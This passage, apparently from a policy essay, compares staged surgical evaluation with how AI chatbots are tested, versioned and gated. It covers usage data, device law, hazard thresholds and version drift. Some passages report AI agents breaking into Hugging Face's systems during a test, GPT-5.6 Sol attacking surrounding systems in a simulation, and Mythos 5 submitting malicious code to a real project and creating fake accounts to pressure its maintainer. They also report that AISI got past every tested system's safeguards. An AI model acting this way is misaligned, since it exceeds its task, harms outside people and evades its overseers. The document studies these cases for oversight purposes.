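Each use in the table could be studied on its own, but the uses have no patient group, alternative or outcome in common. Nobody can detect creep either, because the developer never said any of these uses was outside the plan.

Averaging over all uses does not solve the problem, because improvement in a common use can hide greater danger in a rare one. Suppose a model handles 10,000 conversations about tax and 100 about chest pain. A new version cuts the rate of wrong tax answers from 4 to 2 per cent but raises the rate of dangerous chest-pain answers, such as telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home, from 2 to 4 per cent. Total errors fall from 402 to 204, even though the number of dangerous chest-pain answers doubles.

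Real results can also be mixed. OpenAI replayed old conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast about as many forbidden answers overall as from GPT-5.5. But it expected forbidden sexual content to rise by 40 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of answers, and forbidden answers about mental health to fall by roughly 40 per cent, from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. OpenAI used a lenient statistical test on many categories, so one of these changes could be due to chance. If both are real, whether the new model is safer depends on how much weight each kind of harm gets.

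Even within medicine, the answer varies with the user. On HealthBench Professional, a test built around clinicians' needs, Sol scored 60.5 out of 100, against 51.8 for GPT-5.5. On the older, more general HealthBench, it scored 57.0 against 56.5. OpenAI thinks that test can no longer separate the best models well, which may explain the small gain, but a hospital would still want different evidence from a worried parent.

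### What people ask for

The largest published study of ChatGPT, by researchers from OpenAI and Harvard, covered about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, the research included only consumer accounts, and no human read the messages. Practical guidance made up about 29 per cent of use. The share for seeking information rose from 14 to 24 per cent within a year, while writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent.

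These categories are much too broad to serve as indications. Practical guidance includes workout plans, hobby ideas and school tutoring, according to the United Nations University's summary of the study. Tutoring alone accounted for about a tenth of all messages. Users were sending ChatGPT some 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, so about 250 million of those would have been for tutoring.

More recent data show the same leading uses, but the mix is changing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts requests to make, find or analyse images and other media at 7.8 per cent of messages, after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. The share was above 10 per cent in Brazil and Colombia. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 or over grew by more than ten percentage points in a year. A surgical registry would flag a shift of that size in who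 was having an operation.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the record to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the programming tool Codex. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably understate business and technical work. This matters when comparing companies, because coding was the most common use of Anthropic's Claude in February 2026, at 35 per cent of a sample of one million conversations, as The Decoder reported.

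Anthropic (2026) began sampling Claude conversations continuously for the June edition of its Economic Index. Earlier editions each drew on a single week. An automated classifier sorts what Claude produces into more than 30 types. The most common are explanations (17 per cent of conversations), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). These figures cover the chat product and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, but not the separate programming tool.

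The new sampling shows how much the mix of uses depends on the date and time of day. Personal use rises from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, when people ask more about medical problems, investments and their feelings. Requests for sleep advice peak at around five in the morning. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

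A short preview can miss some uses entirely. The GPT-5.6 preview took place in summer, so OpenAI would have learned little about how the model handles requests during US tax season, even from a random sample of ChatGPT's users. A one-day test on a Tuesday would include too few of the personal conversations that are common on Sundays. Surgeons have a milder version of this problem, since a gallstone operation has the same purpose all year.

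Usage studies record what people ask for but provide almost no information about the results. A count of medical questions, for example, doesn't show whether anyone followed the answers or benefited from doing so. Developers can use these studies to decide which uses to investigate, but they still have to examine the results of those uses themselves.

### Intended purpose in medical-device law

Medical device regulators use a concept close to an indication, called the intended purpose. In Britain, this is the maker's statement of what a product is for, and it helps decide whether the product is a medical device, how risky it is and how much evidence it needs. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) examined how well this works for AI in its AI Airlock programme. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products chosen from 51 applications.

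Two of the seven dealt with the limits of intended purpose. One was TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Its intended purpose is documentation, so a note that adds a diagnosis the doctor never made goes beyond it. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) reports that about 39 per cent of real-world notes showed signs of possible out-of-scope content without active guardrails, compared with 20 per cent with them. Disclaimers did not prevent the problem, because a language model can produce a diagnosis regardless of how it is labelled.

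The testers also found that one filter, designed to stop people from manipulating the system, greatly reduced out-of-scope content in simulations but made no significant difference in real use, where nobody was trying to manipulate it. A second filter, which removes invented content, worked in both settings and presumably accounts for much of the improvement. The figures come from one product, whose maker ran the case study, so other products may produce out-of-scope content more or less often. But TORTUS has a much narrower job than a general chatbot, and a fifth of its notes still contained out-of-scope content with the guardrails on.

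The other product, from the weight-loss company Numan, showed how a purpose can shift without anyone deciding to change it. Participants in an MHRA workshop accepted general advice on diet and exercise as "wellness". They changed their minds when the product explained a patient's own blood results and remembered them over time as part of clinical care, although each feature seemed low-risk by itself. The MHRA now recommends that makers periodically review how their features work together and treat intended purpose as something to maintain throughout a product's life.

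The workshop participants relied on disclaimers and the wording of claims when asked about intended purpose in the abstract, but they paid far more attention to what a product did when shown a concrete example and how people would use it. Even then, diagnosis was hard to define. Telling someone that they appear to have iron-deficiency anaemia sounds like a diagnosis and telling them that their haemoglobin is low does not, but either statement may lead them to buy the same product at the pharmacy.

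In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration also regulates software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. It judges intent mainly by the maker's claims and by how the maker designs and sells the product. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only where it advises health professionals who can check the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that diagnoses patients directly.

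In both countries, a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and makes no medical claims can usually stay outside device law, no matter how many people ask the chatbot about chest pain. If the company sold the same model only for chest pain, it would have to produce clinical evidence. This rewards companies for leaving a model's intended use vague. In surgery, an ethics committee would not approve a proposed operation that had no defined purpose.

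Regulators could look at actual use instead of stated purpose, as the workshop participants did once they had a real product in front of them. The developers' usage data would make that fairly easy. But a regulator that treated every chatbot as a medical device because some people ask it medical questions would also have to treat search engines and encyclopaedias that way. It would need a rule for how much medical use, or what kind of answer, makes a product a medical device, and the MHRA has not yet settled that even for products near the boundary.

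### Narrow products built on general models

A company can also build a product with one job on top of a general model, which restores most of what an indication provides. The Airlock's advisers could discuss whether TORTUS was accurate enough because they had a defined task, a comparison and an outcome to measure. Its precision in real use was 0.989, or roughly one error in 90. Some advisers wanted fewer than one in 100, but clinicians replied that nobody could guarantee that their own transcription was more than 99 per cent accurate. The advisers also pointed out that the severity of errors matters as well as their frequency, and severity is easier to judge when everyone knows what the notes are for.

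Developers of general models also sell products with a defined use. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a model for finding and repairing security weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. A tester can check whether it finds real weaknesses, whether its repairs work and whether it touches systems it should leave alone.

The main drawback of narrow products is that the general one remains available. A patient whose hospital uses a carefully tested note-taker can go home and ask ChatGPT about the same consultation. Tests of a narrow product and of its underlying model also provide little evidence about each other. If TORTUS writes good notes, that is little evidence of how its underlying model would comfort a widow. Makers in the Airlock also found it harder to keep a product within its purpose when another company supplied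 the model and could alter it.

### Thresholds based on hazard

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks, OpenAI assesses how dangerous a model's abilities are, regardless of what customers use it for. The company tracks three hazards: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can speed up its own development. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still lists the same three. A model that reaches the "High" level for a hazard needs safeguards against it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

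OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, when given only a broad goal.

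GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, was rated High but not Critical because in tests it could not complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI then tested its successor, Astra, which scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Specialists then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and separately gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

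Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to be Critical. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber abilities initially limited to a small group of testers.

A hazard threshold gives a gate something to measure without anyone having to list a chatbot's uses. It separated two models released two months apart, and it affected what OpenAI did. It also suits this kind of danger because an attacker's victims need not be users, so a study of satisfied customers would not reveal the threat. Some judgement is still needed, as it is between the stages in surgery, because the definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" and OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

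The larger weakness is that a threshold covers only harms named in advance. GPT-4o's flattery had nothing to do with weapons, hacking or self-improvement, so thresholds for those three hazards would not have caught it. OpenAI's separate checks for flattery and for bad answers about mental health may catch such faults, but they raise questions that an indication would have settled, such as which users to study and how many bad answers are too many.

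Thresholds also measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it tends to do. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, so the agents were not using a model that OpenAI had classed as Critical. OpenAI later built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra, the more capable model, behaved better on this measure, which a ranking by capability alone would not have shown.

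Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by mid-August. Learning from an accident is sensible, and a revision may make the rules stricter. But thresholds that a company can change while its next model is approaching them are less firm than an outcome that surgeons fix before a trial.

Finally, a hazard threshold leaves out benefit, the main concern of a stage 3 trial. Surgeons may accept a dangerous operation if the disease is worse. A useless model with no dangerous abilities would stay below every threshold. OpenAI argues that broad access to GPT-5.6 helps defenders repair weaknesses before criminals find them, and its tests suggested that the model was better at repair than at attack. However, the High and Critical levels do not take such benefits into account.

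Nobody weighs the disruption the safeguards cause either, and it can affect people whose work has nothing to do with the hazard. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. For example, a safeguard against cyberattacks might stop an accountant's long calculation halfway. Preventing attacks may well justify the disruption, but someone would have to measure it to know.

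### Surgeons go beyond the indication too

Defenders of general-purpose AI can reply that surgeons also use operations for indications that were not studied. Hirst and colleagues acknowledge that money, reputation and aggressive marketing can encourage surgeons to use a new operation even when there is little evidence for it. The weight-loss surgeons in Papadia's review often performed operations for which no trial had been completed. If everything offered to the public had to have a defined use, much surgery would have to stop.

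The reply is fair but incomplete. An indication does not prevent creep, but it lets others see it and object. Anatomy also limits creep. A surgeon may remove the gullet of a patient who did not need the operation, but cannot use the technique for tasks outside surgery. And a surgeon who goes beyond the evidence has usually examined the patient, whereas a chatbot's developer learns of a new use only after people have taken it up.

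AI developers have the advantage of seeing changes in use sooner. Anthropic can see the subjects of Claude's conversations change from hour to hour, while a surgical registry may take years to reveal a change in patients. A developer could decide in advance which changes would trigger a review. For instance, if questions about medicines doubled, it would have pharmacists check a sample of the answers before promoting the model further.

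Several makers in the Airlock were interested in adding uses under a plan agreed beforehand. The makers of Eye2Gene, which helps to identify inherited eye diseases, explored adding genes one at a time as researchers characterise them. Octopath, which looks for cancer in tissue samples, had performed well on breast cancer, melanoma and neuroendocrine tumours, and its makers asked whether they could extend it to other cancers without repeating every test. A chatbot's developer could similarly choose a few uses and name the users, the alternative and the outcome for each. It could publish separate results for each use, so that a gain on tax questions would not hide a loss on questions about chest pain.

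Such studies would leave most conversations uncovered, because the ten most common tasks made up only 19 per cent of Claude's traffic in February 2026, down from 24 per cent three months earlier. A developer that can run only ten studies would do better to choose the uses in which a wrong answer does the most damage. Questions about chest pain would then be included, even though they would never be among the most common.

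## Versions that change before they can be studied

A developer that tests how its model answers questions about chest pain is testing one version, which it may have replaced before anyone learns what happened to the people who asked. New operations also change while surgeons are studying them, so IDEAL requires the technique to be stable before an operation leaves stage 2a.

### Why surgeons wait for a stable operation

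Results from different versions of an operation cannot simply be combined. Suppose 20 per cent of a surgeon's first 50 patients have complications. The surgeon then changes the technique, and the rate among the next 50 is 6 per cent. The rate for the whole series is 13 per cent, which is wrong for both versions. If five hospitals each use their own variant, a difference in their complication rates could come from the surgeons, the patients or the variant.

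Hirst and colleagues accept limited changes to the operation during stage 2b. They also expect small differences between surgeons, which researchers can examine through comparisons planned in advance. Before the trial, surgeons agree on a definition of the operation that includes its acceptable variants. When they change the operation, they record when and why, preferably on a chart that shows which patients had which version. Dividing the operation into parts also helps researchers report which part changed. But researchers still lack a good method for deciding when an operation is stable enough.

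### What can change in an AI product

An AI product also has component parts. An answer from ChatGPT depends on at least five things, and OpenAI can change any of them without the others:

- the weights, which are the parameters that training sets;
- the system instructions, hidden text that the company places before every conversation;
- the filters that block some questions or answers;
- the tools and memory, such as web search or notes from earlier conversations;
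- the reasoning effort, meaning how long the model works on a problem before it answers.

Changes in reasoning effort are easy to miss because the model keeps its name and weights. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a slower model for harder questions, at two of its settings. By mistake it also shortened a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February, the day its *ChatGPT release notes* first mentioned any of these changes. Anyone who tested the model at the Extended setting during those 25 days was testing a version that OpenAI had not meant to release.

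### One company's default model in 2026

Most people use whichever model ChatGPT gives them. The release notes give the dates of changes to that default model up to October. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) and Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) report the November change.

| Date in 2026 | Default model | Main change, as OpenAI described it | New name? |
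|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | System instructions for a more conversational personality | No |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, clearer advice | No |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | More accurate answers, better use of web search, fewer caveats | Yes |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers | No |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More accurate and concise, better at reading images | Yes |
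| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural style, fewer long or bulleted answers | No |
| 24 June | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better at following complex instructions and keeping track of a conversation | No |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (Plus and Pro plans), GPT-5.6 Luna (Free and Go) | More reliable facts, more focused answers | Yes |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol (paid plans except Go), GPT-6 Luna (Free and Go, from the next day) | Answers that mix text with charts and interactive tools | Yes |
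| By 24 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | A version tuned for everyday conversation | Yes |

OpenAI changed the default model ten times in about ten months, five times without changing its name. The gaps between changes ranged from 13 to 62 days, with a median of 27. Nobody could have run a three-month trial of the default model on a single version at any point in this period. A study that took six months from its first question to publication would have appeared after OpenAI had moved to a newly named model at least twice.

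ChatGPT changed even during the longest gap, from August to October. On 14 September OpenAI stopped it from automatically switching Plus and Pro users to slower reasoning on harder questions. Users could still choose slower reasoning themselves, but those who did not would now get quick answers to questions that might previously have triggered it.

The notes usually describe the effect OpenAI wanted but not what it changed. Outside the January entry, readers generally cannot tell whether a model that changed but kept its name had new weights, new instructions or both.

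Some of these changes sound trivial, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) points out that small improvements matter in a model that hundreds of millions of people use every day. Small faults matter for the same reason, and they can be hard to detect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

The model can even change in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI generally keeps an old model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor, then moves existing conversations to a newer one. According to its help page on GPT-5.5, older chats now run on newer models and the answers may differ. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December, fans of the model complained that GPT-6.2 was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Fans' complaints are weak evidence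 about the replacement, but these users clearly did not find the two models interchangeable.

### Two versions called GPT-5.6 Sol

In August 2026, OpenAI offered two different models under the name GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave paying ChatGPT users an updated version on 6 August but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work, its products for programming and longer tasks. OpenAI distinguished the two by month in its system card.

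The July version scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, the test built around clinicians' needs, but the version in ChatGPT from August scored 54.0. Reasoning effort may explain some or all of the gap. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to match most everyday use, and may have done the same for the health tests. Even so, a hospital or doctor that chose ChatGPT in August because of the July result would have relied on a score from a different version, and perhaps a different setting.

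OpenAI also reused some of July's evidence. It did not test whether the August models could speed up AI development, because Sol's general abilities were similar to those of the July version. It skipped one of three tests of advanced biological design because the other two had settled the overall result. It got its hacking results from near-final versions of the August models, which then received no new training aimed at hacking.

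This was a reasonable shortcut for dangers that depend on ability. On a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, the July version succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time and the August version 5.3 per cent. Both were so far below the 30 per cent that would cause concern that a small difference between them could not matter much. OpenAI in effect treated the August model as an acceptable variant of the July one, though it made that judgement itself, about a model it was ready to release. Similar ability is much weaker evidence that two models will treat a lonely or suicidal user the same way, and OpenAI did run new tests for that.

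### How far a model drifts under one name

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent. Every number in the test was prime, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "not prime". Neither was really working it out, so the drop was not evidence of a collapse in ability. After Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, the scores became 84 and 51 per cent.

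The episode shows that a model's score can change even when its ability does not. But a change in behavior can be just as disruptive as a change in ability. In the same study, the June version more often wrapped its code in formatting marks, which would break any program that tried to run the output directly, even if the code was correct.

More recent figures, from OpenAI's own tests, appear in its August system card, which scores the original GPT-5.5 Instant, the May update and the June update separately. The table converts these scores into the share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules.

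| Test | Original (5 May) | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 16.1% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| Gore | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% |
| Sexual content | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 17.1% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Hate | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |

OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so failure rates in ordinary use are far lower. But the failure rate on the self-harm tests fell by four-fifths in 50 days while the model's name stayed the same. A study of GPT-5.5 Instant done in early May would have greatly overstated the danger of the version people were using in July.

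The choice of version also affects comparisons between models. August's Sol, at 9.9 per cent, did worse on self-harm than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant but much better than the original version. An article comparing "GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5" could report either a decline or an improvement. OpenAI used the June version, which was the fairer choice because Sol was replacing it.

Some of the change in scores may be noise. The models' scores on hate include 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965, which match zero, one and two failures out of 57. If the test was that small, the apparent worsening in June comes from two bad answers.

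The tests change as well. In July OpenAI could not properly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed its simulation method. It had also merged its tests for hate and harassment, and it warned readers not to compare scores across system cards. Surgeons would have the same problem if they redefined a complication halfway through a series. Unlike surgeons, AI developers can remedy this by running an old model through the new test, as OpenAI does for its comparison tables.

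### Pinned snapshots

The simplest way to study a stable model is to keep using one snapshot, or dated version. Software developers can often request one through an interface called an API, but they can also request a name that always leads to the newest version. February's update to GPT-5.2 Instant reached developers as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. By May the new default was simply "chat-latest", according to Tarre (2026), *OpenAI replaces ChatGPT default model with GPT-5.5 Instant*. A hospital whose software uses "chat-latest" gets a new model whenever OpenAI changes the model behind that name.

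With a pinned snapshot, any new set of weights counts as a new version, and the customer decides when to switch, until the developer retires the old one. Pinning suits research well if researchers also record the instructions, tools and reasoning effort. It is less suitable as a safety measure, because a counselling service that had pinned the original GPT-5.5 Instant would have missed the large improvement on self-harm in June. ChatGPT's ordinary users cannot pin a version, so results from a snapshot may not apply to the version they are using.

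### Change plans approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for software that improves every few months. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, the process works as follows:

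1. The maker lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining a tumour detector on images from a new scanner.
2. For each change, it sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the score that the new version must reach.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. The maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the new version passes.
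6. If a version fails, the maker does not release it. A change outside the plan goes back to the ordinary rules and may need a new review.

A change counts as a new version if the plan does not cover it. The FDA approves the plan's limits beforehand, and the maker decides whether a change falls within them. This is stricter than IDEAL, under which surgeons may change a technique first and explain the change afterwards.

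A chatbot's developer could write such a plan for routine updates to tone or style. If OpenAI had promised not to release any update that raised the failure rate on any test in the table by more than two percentage points, the May update would have passed. The June update would have failed on hate and on sexual content involving minors, despite its large improvement on self-harm. OpenAI would then have had to run larger tests to rule out chance, retrain the model, or explain why the improvement justified an exception, so the losses would have been harder to overlook.

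The FDA's plans also depend on an intended use, and changes must stay within it. A general-purpose model has no intended use, so a plan could cover only the harms and uses the developer had named in advance, not anything else a new version turned out to do.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applications. If the provider makes a substantial modification, the system has to go through its conformity assessment again. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count, which allows something like the FDA's plans. The provider normally decides first whether a modification is substantial, and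 regulators can challenge that decision later.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same general-purpose model, including later updates. As a rough guide, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third as much computing power as went into the original.

This is a workable way to decide who has legal duties, but it does not reflect how a model behaves. The original and June versions of GPT-5.5 Instant would count as one model if they came from the same initial training, even though one failed the self-harm test five times as often as the other. An outside company could also remove a model's safeguards using a tiny fraction of the original computing power, far below the threshold.

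### Testing again after a jump in ability

Developers' safety policies tend to require new tests when a model's abilities grow. A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a model had used four times as much effective computing power as the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Effective computing power also accounts for better training methods. OpenAI applied the same idea in August when it skipped tests because Sol's abilities had hardly changed. Under such a rule, a version counts as new when it can do considerably more, and the developer decides whether it can.

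The rule is well suited to hazards like cyberattacks, where the danger grows with the model's capability. It would not have caught the GPT-4o update, which made the model more flattering but not much more capable.

### Which changes need a fresh gate

All these remedies depend on deciding what the gate applies to. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which asks whether approval regulation would suit frontier models, points out that drug regulators have an identifiable unit, usually a molecule. An AI model is harder to identify as a single unit. Companies along the supply chain can retrain it on new examples or build it into software that lets it plan and use tools, and either step can change the risk without producing an obviously new product. Regulators also need comparable units to combine evidence. They can learn from thousands of hip-implant patients together only if those patients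 received the same implant.

But Carpenter and Ezell also note that the law helps define the unit for drugs, through categories such as the "Investigational New Drug". Lawmakers or developers could do this for AI by treating the whole configuration (weights, instructions, filters, tools and reasoning effort) as the unit. Each configuration would get a public number, and each change would get a dated entry in a log, as IDEAL asks of surgeons. Most changes would then need only a check proportionate to the harm they could do.

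| Change | Example from OpenAI in 2026 | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| A much more capable model | GPT-6 Astra | A full gate, with new hazard tests and staged exposure |
| The same model with a new power to act | ChatGPT Work filling in forms on websites where the user is signed in (August) | A fresh gate for the new power |
| Further training under the same name | June update to GPT-5.5 Instant | All the standard tests again, with limits set beforehand, then a small rollout |
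| New system instructions | GPT-5.2 Instant's personality (January) | Tests of behaviour, including flattery, then a small rollout |
| Less reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 Thinking (January) | Accuracy tests at every setting |
| A stricter filter | The stronger cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 | Immediate release, then a count of the legitimate requests it blocks |
| A change of layout | Larger pasted texts becoming attachments (June) | No gate |

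A model should pass a gate before it gains new powers, even when its weights stay the same. A misunderstood request that would only produce a bad answer in a chat could lead a model in a signed-in browser to send an incorrect form to a government office. OpenAI requires the user's confirmation before consequential actions such as payments, and a gate could test how often this step prevents mistakes. Urgent repairs should not have to wait for a gate, because the delay can extend the harm they are meant to fix, as a week of testing would have done before OpenAI's emergency change to GPT-4o's instructions.

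Small changes can also add up. On OpenAI's test of hateful content in requests that include images, the failure rate rose from 0.2 per cent for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.8 per cent for the three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, and to 1.4 per cent for August's Sol. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between Sol and the version before it, and chance may account for part of the trend. But the rate rose sevenfold in four steps of at most 0.6 percentage points each. A developer that compares each version only with its predecessor could approve every step of such an increase, so it should also compare each one with the last version that went through a full gate.

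## Capabilities and faults found after release

A model can turn out to do more than its tests showed even if its developer never changes it, so retesting every new version won't catch everything. Outsiders connect it to new software, pay for more computing time or find better ways to use it. Operations surprise surgeons too, but usually in narrower ways.

### Late findings in surgery

By stage 4, surgeons know what an operation is for and how to do it. According to Hirst and colleagues, the remaining task is to watch for rare or late harms, new indications and changes in the quality of the work. The people who run the registry know roughly what to look for, such as a hernia repair that fails after ten years or an unusual complication in one patient in 5,000.

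Drug regulators have the same advantage. Carpenter and Ezell say that a drug could in theory go wrong in infinitely many ways, but that the list is usually manageable in practice. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have developed standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate its probability. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI fits this pattern poorly because some of its possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to estimate their probability.

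Surgeons sometimes discover that an operation does more than they intended. Weight-loss operations, for example, turned out to improve type 2 diabetes. That discovery did not change the operations' effect on diabetes, whereas a model's abilities can keep growing for as long as people find better tools for it or spend more on running it.

### How an unchanged model comes to do more

Before release, testers use elicitation to bring out a model's full abilities. After release, far more people outside the developer do the same work. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), an early review of elicitation methods, expressed each improvement as the extra training compute a developer would have needed to get the same result. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more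 than a twentyfold increase. The review covered methods that leave the model's weights unchanged as well as light retraining, which typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

The easiest way to find new capabilities in a released model is to write a better prompt. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt asked for the working as well as the answer. Developers now train their models to reason this way by default, so asking for it adds less than it did.

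Tools and agent software let a model act on the world. Agent software, also called scaffolding, runs the model in a loop so it can plan a step, use a tool, read the result and try again. The trade association techUK reports in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that the institute found scaffolding to be a key factor in advancing what AI systems can do.

One of AISI's own tests showed how much a single tool, internet access, can change the effects of a model's behaviour. The institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and gave it access to the internet, as was then standard in such tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In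 a sealed simulation, none of those runs could have reached anyone outside. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says that nobody was harmed. It identified the incident in July, a month after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners. The model was running without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result does not show how often customers would see such behaviour.

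McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured the effect of computing time more carefully in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain from the larger budget | Average gain from attempts after the first |
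|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
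| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added. The averages also hide wide differences between models. The 11.7 points on FrontierMath amount to between one and two problems, because the researchers used only 12.

Further attempts help most when the model gets feedback on whether each one worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Extra computing time may therefore add more to the danger of cyberattacks than to the value of medical advice, because a hacker soon finds out whether an attack has worked, while a patient with five different answers about chest pain cannot tell which is best. On AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving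 when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

Other studies found smaller gains. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that spending more than 80 cents per task raised GPT-5.5's score on Cybench, a hacking test, by only 2.6 percentage points, because the model had solved most of the tasks within its reach for less. On a defensive exercise, extra money and tool use made no meaningful difference. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two models that solved nearly all the tasks they could with fewer than 2.5 million tokens, so doubling the limit to 5 million added almost nothing.

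All these results make sense if computing time helps mainly with tasks that are just out of a model's reach at the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The oldest stopped improving with more computing time, apparently because it lacked the ability, while the newest stopped improving because it had already completed most of the steps. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a test that keeps the same small budget every year will increasingly understate what new models can do.

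Users also invent uses that testers did not anticipate. If a small firm connects a general-purpose model to its payroll software, the model can do something its developer never tested. The added capability is hard to measure because there is no baseline for a use nobody had thought of.

Finally, someone may get past a model's safeguards, as an outsider reportedly did with Fable 5. The model gains no new ability, but more people can then use a dangerous one it already had. In December 2025 the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about fortyfold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. That is a large improvement, but several hours is still short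 compared with the months a model will be on sale.

### From 11 hours to more than 270

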